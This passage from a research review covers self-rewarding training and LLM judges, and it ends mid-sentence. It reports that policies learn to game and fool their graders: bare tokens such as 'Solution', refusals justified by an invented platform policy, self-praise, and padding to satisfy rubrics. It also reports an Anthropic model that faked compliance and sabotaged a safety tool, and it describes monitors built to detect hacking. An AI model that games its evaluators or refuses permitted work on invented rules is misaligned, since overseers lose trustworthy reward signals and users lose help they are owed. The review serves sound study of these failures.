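Their explanation is that the preference pairs constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B, another in which B beats A, and none involving C. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equally likely. A policy that writes A and B half the time each therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that writes C almost every time and keeps A and B equally likely. Rafailov and colleagues saw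 the same drift in a small simulated task with a single preference pair, where all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

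## Training a model on its own verdicts

If a set of preference pairs never includes answer C, DPO doesn't stop the policy from drifting towards C. Self-rewarding training partly fixes this, because the model writes new answers in every round. If it has drifted towards C, C gets a grade in the next round, but that grade comes from the model itself.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a well-known version of this loop with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written instructions with answers, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round then went as follows:

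1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model gives each answer a mark out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and takes the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest marks become the accepted and rejected answers of a pair, unless their marks are equal.
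5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds. After the first, GPT-4 rated the new model's answers better in 55.5% of comparisons and the old model's better in 11.7%, with ties in the rest. After the second, the figures were 47.7% and 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and the later models again did better.

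The model also became a slightly better judge. It ranked pairs of answers in the same order as human raters 78.7% of the time before the first round and 81.7% after the second, although neither round added any grading examples. If this continued, improvements in the model and in its grades would reinforce each other.

However, the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and both the model's own grades and GPT-4's comparisons may favour long answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. They also used an outside judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide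 when to stop each round, so the loop did not rely entirely on the model's own verdicts.

### When self-grading works

Self-grading is most promising when an answer is easier to check than to find. In the Countdown puzzle, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination can take a long search, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, as both the policy and the judge on this puzzle. They kept the judge's weights fixed while training the policy, and showed the judge only the final expression.

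The experiment used four judging prompts. With three of them, the judge rejected nearly all wrong expressions at first, but the policy later found wrong ones that the judge accepted. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge remained reliable throughout training, and the policy improved by about 20%, similar to a policy graded by a program. Even on a task with an easy check, whether training worked depended on the wording of the judge's instructions.

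A policy can improve even when its judge makes mistakes, as it did on simple integration problems where Qwen, the judge, accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. This fits the straight-line formula from Cai and colleagues, since correct answers received an average reward of about 0.9 and wrong ones about 0.1. Simonds and colleagues then trained a model on generated variants of problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. It scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam, which they report as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%, a difference of a fifth of a problem on the 20-problem exam.

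Another experiment gives better evidence that checking can be easier than solving. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger Qwen model went from solving 50% of the problems to 67%, though GPT-4o itself solved only 42%. A judge can check a proposed integral by differentiating it, without finding the integral first.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied how accurate self-grades need to be. They trained several small models to answer safely and measured how often each model's grades of its own answers agreed with those of GPT-5, the gold-standard grader. Llama-3.1-8B started with 84.8% agreement. Its answer quality, as GPT-5 scored it, rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds.

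Zhu and colleagues then repeated the training with some of the correct grades deliberately reversed. When initial agreement was 80.6%, answer quality rose by only 0.3 points over three rounds. At 72.1% agreement it fell by 13.3 points, and at 17% agreement it fell to 11.6%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, though at different levels of agreement. Even without added errors, its initial agreement was 71.8%, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4%.

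Bad grades can train the policy to give worse answers and, because the policy is also the judge, make its later grades worse. To separate these effects, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. At 72.1% initial agreement, the first update lowered answer quality by about half a point with either judge. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when the judge stayed fixed.

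Freezing the judge in the Countdown experiment did not stop the policy from finding wrong answers that the judge accepted. The result from Zhu and colleagues does not show that freezing is enough, because they reversed grades at random, and random errors give a policy no particular kind of wrong answer to learn.

### An audit with hidden answers

A single-author preprint from July 2026 tested self-grading against an answer key hidden from both the policy and the judge. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and graded them. The author then trained it with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. The author checked the results on 1,319 other questions, whose whole-number answers leave little room for dispute.

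The policy had to reply in a short, fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, so it got only about 20% of the questions right. Training did not change its accuracy, but the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs.

Cai and colleagues' straight-line formula gives the judge's pass rate at any level of accuracy. Subtracting the accuracy itself leaves the gap between the two figures, where FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects:

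$$\text{gap} = (1-\text{accuracy}) \times \text{FPR} - \text{accuracy} \times \text{FNR} \;\le\; 1-\text{accuracy}$$

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and that maximum equals the share of wrong answers. At 20% accuracy the maximum is 0.80, and training raised the gap from 0.52 to 0.74. By the end, the judge must have accepted at least 92.5% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every correct one.

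The same ceiling limits how far the result applies. A policy with 95% accuracy can have a gap of at most 0.05, however the judge grades. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems with reasoning on, so most of the possible gap came from switching reasoning off. The experiment is therefore a better guide to tasks near the limit of a model's ability than to grade-school mathematics. Larger models still had the problem when their reasoning was switched off. On a subset of 128 questions, the final gap was 0.64 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.53 for one with 14 billion.

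A control run based the reward on an exact match with the answer key instead of the judge's verdict. The inflation disappeared, so DPO alone had not caused it. Accuracy didn't improve in the control run either, so the judge was not the only reason for the lack of progress. This policy had little to gain from two rounds of training, even with a perfect grader.

### Why other judges accept the same errors

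Judges from two other model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, also graded the trained policy's answers to test whether it had learned a trick that works only on its own judge. In one run, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, or 55% of the total. If their errors had been independent, they would all have accepted about 47%. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so requiring all three to agree helped very little. The rate at which all three accepted wrong answers was worse when averaged over three runs, at 65%.

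Using this three-judge ensemble as the reward did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73% during training. The false-positive rate of a larger Qwen model that played no part in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. Training against a Llama judge alone still left a gap of 0.40.

The preprint attributes this to the judges' shared sense of what looks plausible. A neat calculation may make every judge more likely to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is right. A policy that writes neater calculations then raises all three acceptance rates. Once each judge accepts 95% of such answers, about 86% will pass all three even if the judges' remaining errors are independent. Requiring unanimity helps when judges make different mistakes, but here the policy learns to write wrong answers that they all accept.

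Selection has a similar effect without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and then acted as its own judge to choose the best. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share of programs that passed hidden unit tests by 0.20 for a single program and by 0.59 for the best of 16. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. Under the bell-curve model of selection, stronger selection would have kept improving the programs, so the judge's errors were not the harmless kind that model assumes.

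The judge's instructions also affected the gap. When a Llama judge chose among the same programs, a strict prompt made it accept too few, with a gap of −0.11. A more lenient prompt raised the gap to 0.72.

### Making the judge answer first

The ordinary judge already had instructions to solve each problem independently. With a firmer prompt to recompute the answer and reject the submission if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one, and accept only if the two matched. That is about one wrong answer accepted on this subset of 128 questions, even though the judge could see the submitted answer from the start. The same change reduced a Llama judge's false-positive rate to 3.5%.

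A simple bound explains the improvement. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must have written that same wrong answer itself. If the submission has no influence on what the judge writes, then

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{judge's solving accuracy}$$

A judge that solves 93% of problems correctly should have a false-positive rate of at most about 7% if it grades submissions against its own solutions. The earlier judge's rate was 71.9%, so it must have relied on the submissions rather than on independent solutions.

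The solving accuracy in this bound must be measured on the questions the policy got wrong, which may be harder than average. Suppose the judge fails on 7% of all questions. If the policy fails on 80%, the judge fails on at most 7/80 of the questions the policy got wrong, or about 9%. If the policy fails on only 20%, that share could be as high as 7/20, or 35%. If both fail on exactly the same 7%, the bound gives no protection. The handicapped policy was an easy case for this remedy because the judge could solve most of the questions the policy got wrong.

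The remedy also worked during training, in a stricter version where the judge solved the problem without seeing the submission. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. Accuracy stayed about the same, as it had with the answer key.

A judge that cannot solve the problem gains nothing from answering first. In the programming experiment, the judge with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly worse when it had to commit to a solution first, and its gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23, a much smaller improvement than in mathematics. This is partly because two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge has to use judgement again to compare them, as it would with two essays, instead of checking directly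 whether they match, as it can with two numbers.

Results with a second policy, Gemma-3-12B, were less consistent. In three of five runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation, so even a policy with plenty of room for error doesn't always learn to fool its judge. The author tested the solve-first judge in three of these five runs, and it prevented inflation in all three. But it was a different model from the ordinary judge, with reasoning switched on and up to 2,048 tokens per verdict instead of 256, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra computation. All of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how a frontier model would do.

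### Training on majority votes

When a model grades its own work by solving the problem again, it is comparing two of its own attempts. Majority-vote training compares many. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. Every solution that ended in the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0.

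A model can improve without any outside information by becoming more consistent. Suppose that on seven of ten problems, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will get the seven problems right every time and the other three wrong every time, so its accuracy will rise to 70%. Accuracy rises in this example because the model was already right more often than wrong on most of the problems.

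*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a related method that rewards each answer with its log-probability under the current model. In the simplest case, each round squares every answer's probability and rescales the results. A 60–40 split becomes 69–31 after one round and 84–16 after two. Those guarantees concern a model's confidence in its answers, so they don't apply to the verdicts of an LLM judge.

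Shafayat and colleagues found that early in training, voting roughly matched the best results of training on the true answers for two sets of competition problems, MATH and AIME. At its peak, the model scored about twice as high on separate test problems as it had before training. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the voting reward and the KL divergence both rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

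This collapse goes beyond what happened in the ten-problem example, where the model still gave each problem its own answer. A model that answers "0" to everything also agrees with itself perfectly, so it earns the full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a small Qwen model doing this. Asked how much sucrose to add to some water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. All of its attempts gave 0, so the reward was 1.

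Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. The first was to track accuracy on a small labelled set and stop training before the collapse. For this, 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which held off the collapse for three passes through the data. This worked even when they chose the easy problems by how often the model agreed with itself, which requires no labels. The third was to collect the original model's votes once and use them as fixed labels, which was more stable than updating the votes throughout training and performed about as well.

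A frozen judge may accept a new kind of wrong answer that the policy discovers later. Fixed labels avoid this problem because only one final answer to each question earns a reward. The policy can still learn the errors already in the labels, but it can't add new ones. However, the labels don't improve as the model does.

These results come from one model family, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when training without labels works. It notes that gains can also come from contamination, where a model has already seen the test problems, or from rewards unrelated to correctness. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, so it can't find a majority to reward among thirty-two essays on the same subject, which will not agree word for word.

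### Learning from hints instead of grades

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend self-training to open-ended tasks without a judge's score. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. A second, the Generator, answers the question once with the hint and once without it. DPO then trains the Generator to prefer the answer it gave with the hint, using a prompt that leaves the hint out. The aim is for the Generator to write as well without hints as it does with them.

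To train the Proposer, Huang and colleagues measure how much a hint changes the Generator's view of its own unassisted answer. If that answer has $T$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the measure for question $q$ and hint $h$ is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ln \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \ln \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $a_t$. If every token had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ would be about 0.22. A large δ means that the hint makes the original answer much less likely. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the question was hard and the hint was useful.

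A misleading hint can also produce a high δ, because δ measures how much an answer changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the Generator answers "Canberra". If the hint wrongly states that the capital is the country's largest city, the Generator may switch to "Sydney". δ would be high, and the resulting pair would teach the Generator to prefer the wrong answer.

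The Proposer can also exploit δ directly. Huang and colleagues therefore reduce its reward for hints of more than 200 characters and for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The penalty for a 500-character hint is 0.09, more than the average δ in any category of the pairs they kept for training in the first round. They also discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints are more likely to give away the answer. This filter made only a modest difference. In the first round, the average score across seven measures rose from 33.95% before training to 34.65% without the filter and 34.96% with it.

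After two rounds of G-Zero, the average rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero, a self-play method that uses majority votes, lowered both averages, although it did better than G-Zero on mathematics with the Qwen model. Results were mixed on open-ended chat, where G-Zero's approach should matter most: Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. An LLM judge decided these comparisons, so although G-Zero trains without a judge, its chat evaluation still depends on one.

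Huang and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the method can come close to the best possible policy, assuming that the questions cover a wide enough range and that true reward has a simple linear form. The remaining gap still includes a term that grows with the square root of the errors in the preference pairs. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the hinted answer is the better one in most pairs, which cannot be checked using δ.

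## Answers written to please a separate judge

A model that grades its own answers often accepts its own mistakes. One remedy is to have a different model do the grading, and Liu and colleagues studied what policies learn from such a judge. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger model's scores in place of the true reward. This gold-standard grader, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

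Some judges gave a mark straight away. The others, called reasoning judges, wrote out an assessment first. Their training had two stages. They learned to imitate the gold-standard grader's own written reasoning, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for getting close to its marks. A judge that gave $\hat s$ where the gold-standard grader had given $s$ earned

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

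so an error of two marks still earned about 0.95, and an error of nine marks earned nothing.

Three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) then trained against these judges. The gold-standard grader periodically marked each policy's answers to 1,000 prompts not in the training data.

Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their gold-standard scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy with that judge at four KL penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, and saw similar reward hacking at every weight.

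The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained against them also scored higher with the gold-standard grader as training went on. Those scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

### Refusals that earned full marks

Liu and colleagues then read the Llama policy's responses. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The model replied that it could not write essays "per platform policy". It added a line marking the end of the response, a comment that the response had correctly refused, and the text of an invented policy that banned 350-word essays and advice on personal habits. The gold-standard grader treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9.

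The policy did this consistently across the 100 or so outputs the researchers inspected. The grader already had instructions to look for answers crafted to win high marks and to treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to describe this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. In Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies did not do as well as the Llama policy.

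In a smaller experiment, the judge compared pairs of answers instead of grading them one at a time. The resulting Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It added made-up requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as the user's own. In the baseline run of the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the policy used a related trick, impersonating the judge.

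The usual test of a judge, which measures how well it agrees with a better judge on a fixed set of answers, showed none of this. The figures below use Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold-standard grader | Policies' gold-standard score by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
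| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

Training against the judge with the best agreement led to ordinary reward hacking, while training against a judge with agreement four points lower led to high gold-standard scores. The answers used to test agreement came from a range of existing models, none of which had trained against these judges, so the test contained few outputs like the ones that decided the training result.

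The two groups in the table differed in whether the judges had learned to imitate the gold-standard grader's reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that detailed supervision of the judge matters. But the policies' high scores came from refusals, which suggests that the judges may have learned the grader's weaknesses along with its skill, so answers that fooled the small judge also fooled the large grader. The same answers fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used to train the judges, so the weakness is probably not limited to one model. Gao and colleagues treated a policy that exploits the gold-standard grader as only a theoretical concern, but it happened here, and the scores alone would not have revealed it.

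### Credit for a single word

Such tricks can work even when the judge has the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and replied yes or no. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked correct.

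The researchers then gave ten responses of this kind, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Every acceptance was an error. The last column shows agreement with people on 500 genuine attempts at the questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
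|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

Qwen2.5-72B's judgments matched people's almost as well as GPT-4o's did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The fixed test again missed this weakness because people making a serious attempt at a question don't answer with only a colon, and neither do models before training.

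Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, accepted the single word "Solution" as an answer to 90.9% of AIME competition problems. If the judge is otherwise accurate, a policy that tries to solve the problems is rewarded about as often as it succeeds. Any policy that solves fewer than nine in ten therefore gets more reward by answering "Solution", which is why the run collapsed.

Larger judges did not have lower false-positive rates. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model had the lowest rate but almost no ability to grade. The rate then rose with model size, fell at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority of five votes lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

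Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better on mathematics. On GSM8K, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been checking whether the correct answer fitted the question, which it always does, instead of whether it fitted the response. The change helped less on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer. On one such set, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

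Zhao and colleagues also retrained a judge on examples of the problem. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses and matched GPT-4o in its agreement with people. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from those examples. The researchers had also fixed the ten test phrases in advance, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. They found that phrases similar in meaning to the originals could work too, with "mental process" earning credit from GPT-4o on 16.1% of GSM8K questions.

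### Rubrics and what they leave out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates errors caused by graders crediting criteria the answer doesn't meet from errors caused by gaps in the rubrics.

Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the results. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

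To separate real progress from grading error, the study examines only the criteria for which the policy has newly earned credit. Suppose the policy earns credit for 100 equally weighted criteria that it missed at the previous checkpoint, 25 updates earlier. If all three panel judges reject the same 65 credits, the exploitation rate is 65%. A credit stands if even one judge accepts it, so the measure probably understates exploitation.

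Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, most of the score that training was adding came from credit that no panel judge would have given. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

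The study sorted 53,447 wrongly given credits by cause. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, for example by giving a dose but not the required warning about alcohol. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right subject but did not make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to exploit the same kinds of grading error more often, rather than finding new kinds.

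Consulting a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric. In training with the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking midway through, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. Nothing in the weak grader's own scores indicated that training should stop before the end.

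Better grading reduced the damage to overall quality but did not make up for what the rubrics left out. On a seven-point scale, judges without the rubric rated overall quality 2.26 points lower after medical training with the weak grader and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. On scientific questions, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. The panel judges preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 on the seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

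The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but impossible to list every way it might be padded or subtly false. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational because the researchers did not train on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once.

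The comparison without rubrics also used AI judges, so their preference does not prove lower quality. But AI judges' best-known bias is towards long answers, which can't explain why they preferred the shorter ones here. The rising HealthBench score is also less reassuring than it looks, because 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics goes to criteria that reward including something.

### Judges with planted biases

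An ordinary judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance which of them a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this easier to study by adding one known bias to a judge. The reward in their experiments was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was one of four: particular words, a rigid output format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer within the answer itself. Qwen3-4B was the policy, and it trained on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions.

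Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. Wang and colleagues considered hacking to have started once the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature had both passed set thresholds. They compared the starting step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of finding the feature were half as high in good answers as in poor ones.

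| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, hacking began sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers, because legitimate training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the policy took several hundred steps to learn to use it. There were only three runs per task, but the pattern fits the late, sudden success of the invented refusals, which the original Llama model would almost never have written. A short trial run can therefore miss a judge's worst bias. The two runs without hacking, which used blessings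 on the instruction task and format on medical questions, may have ended too early.

Policies usually exploited a bias quickly once they had found it. The share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run but one. The exception was the run with the rigid format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when prompted to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus did not speed up this stage.

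The planted biases made the policies worse. On a separate test of instruction following, ordinary training raised the policy's score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. Yet on Arena-Hard, which uses another AI judge, the self-praising policy scored higher than the ordinarily trained one, 10.5 to 8.5. The corresponding policy for medical questions did worse on both kinds of test, which suggests that self-praise doesn't always win higher scores from a new judge.

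Wang and colleagues count a clean score above 0.5 as success, so a bonus of 0.5 is large, and natural biases are likely to be weaker. Policies found the biases in the same order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The clean score also comes from an AI judge, Qwen3.5-27B, which has biases of its own.

The researchers knew when hacking had begun in each run, so they could also test ways of detecting it. They built an AI agent that reads only the prompts, answers, rubrics and visible scores from a training log and compares early answers with late ones. Its best version's estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately found no hacking in three of the six. A single answer that praises itself can look merely confident, and the pattern is visible only when it is compared with the policy's earlier answers. All six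 runs contained hacking, so this test does not measure false alarms.

### Whether the habit spreads

A policy that learns to exploit its grader might also misbehave on ungraded tasks. The evidence so far comes mostly from programming tasks, where the grader is a set of tests rather than an LLM judge.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. In a summary quoted in thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent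 Misalignment*, the researchers wrote that the change happened at the exact point where the model learned to hack. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming.

When the training prompt said that hacking was allowed, the model still learned to hack, but its other misbehaviour largely disappeared. Strict warnings against hacking made that other misbehaviour worse. The researchers' theory is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to break rules in general, while cheating with permission teaches it only how to cheat.

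Later work suggests that permission to reward hack works only in some forms. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It then trained them on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model could pass by hard-coding outputs to match the tests or by exiting before they ran. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

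The effect also varies between models and set-ups. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found that a version of GPT-4o trained to hack rewards gave no misaligned answers on the study's main test. However, a feature associated with toxic personas was more active in the model than before, though less so than in models trained on bad advice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open attempt to reproduce the Anthropic experiment on competition programming problems, also reported a qualified result.

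In another Anthropic study, published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat in training later developed more serious misalignment, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *AI 作弊率测试出炉*. Tests before release may not reveal such problems. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it could not identify a single root cause.

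Finished models differ enormously in how often they exploit a scoring system. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates for current models across 25 scenarios, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports from TechCrunch:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
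| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

These figures cover scoring loopholes in agent tasks generally, not only errors by LLM judges. They also describe models after training, in a fixed set of situations. A model with a low rate could still learn to exploit a judge if trained further against one, as the Llama policy did over about a thousand steps.

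## Behaviour that succeeds only with simulated partners

Training can go wrong even when the grader marks every conversation correctly, because a model may have played the user in all of them. Behaviour is unrealistic if it earns reward in training only because the simulated partner responds as no person would. Suppose an airline's service agent asks for six details in one message. A simulated customer supplies all six in order, but most real customers answer one or two questions and ignore the rest.

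Let $V_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward with simulated partners and $V_{\text{people}}(\pi)$ its average reward with people, both under the same accurate grader. Training has produced harmful unrealistic behaviour if it has moved the policy from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ with

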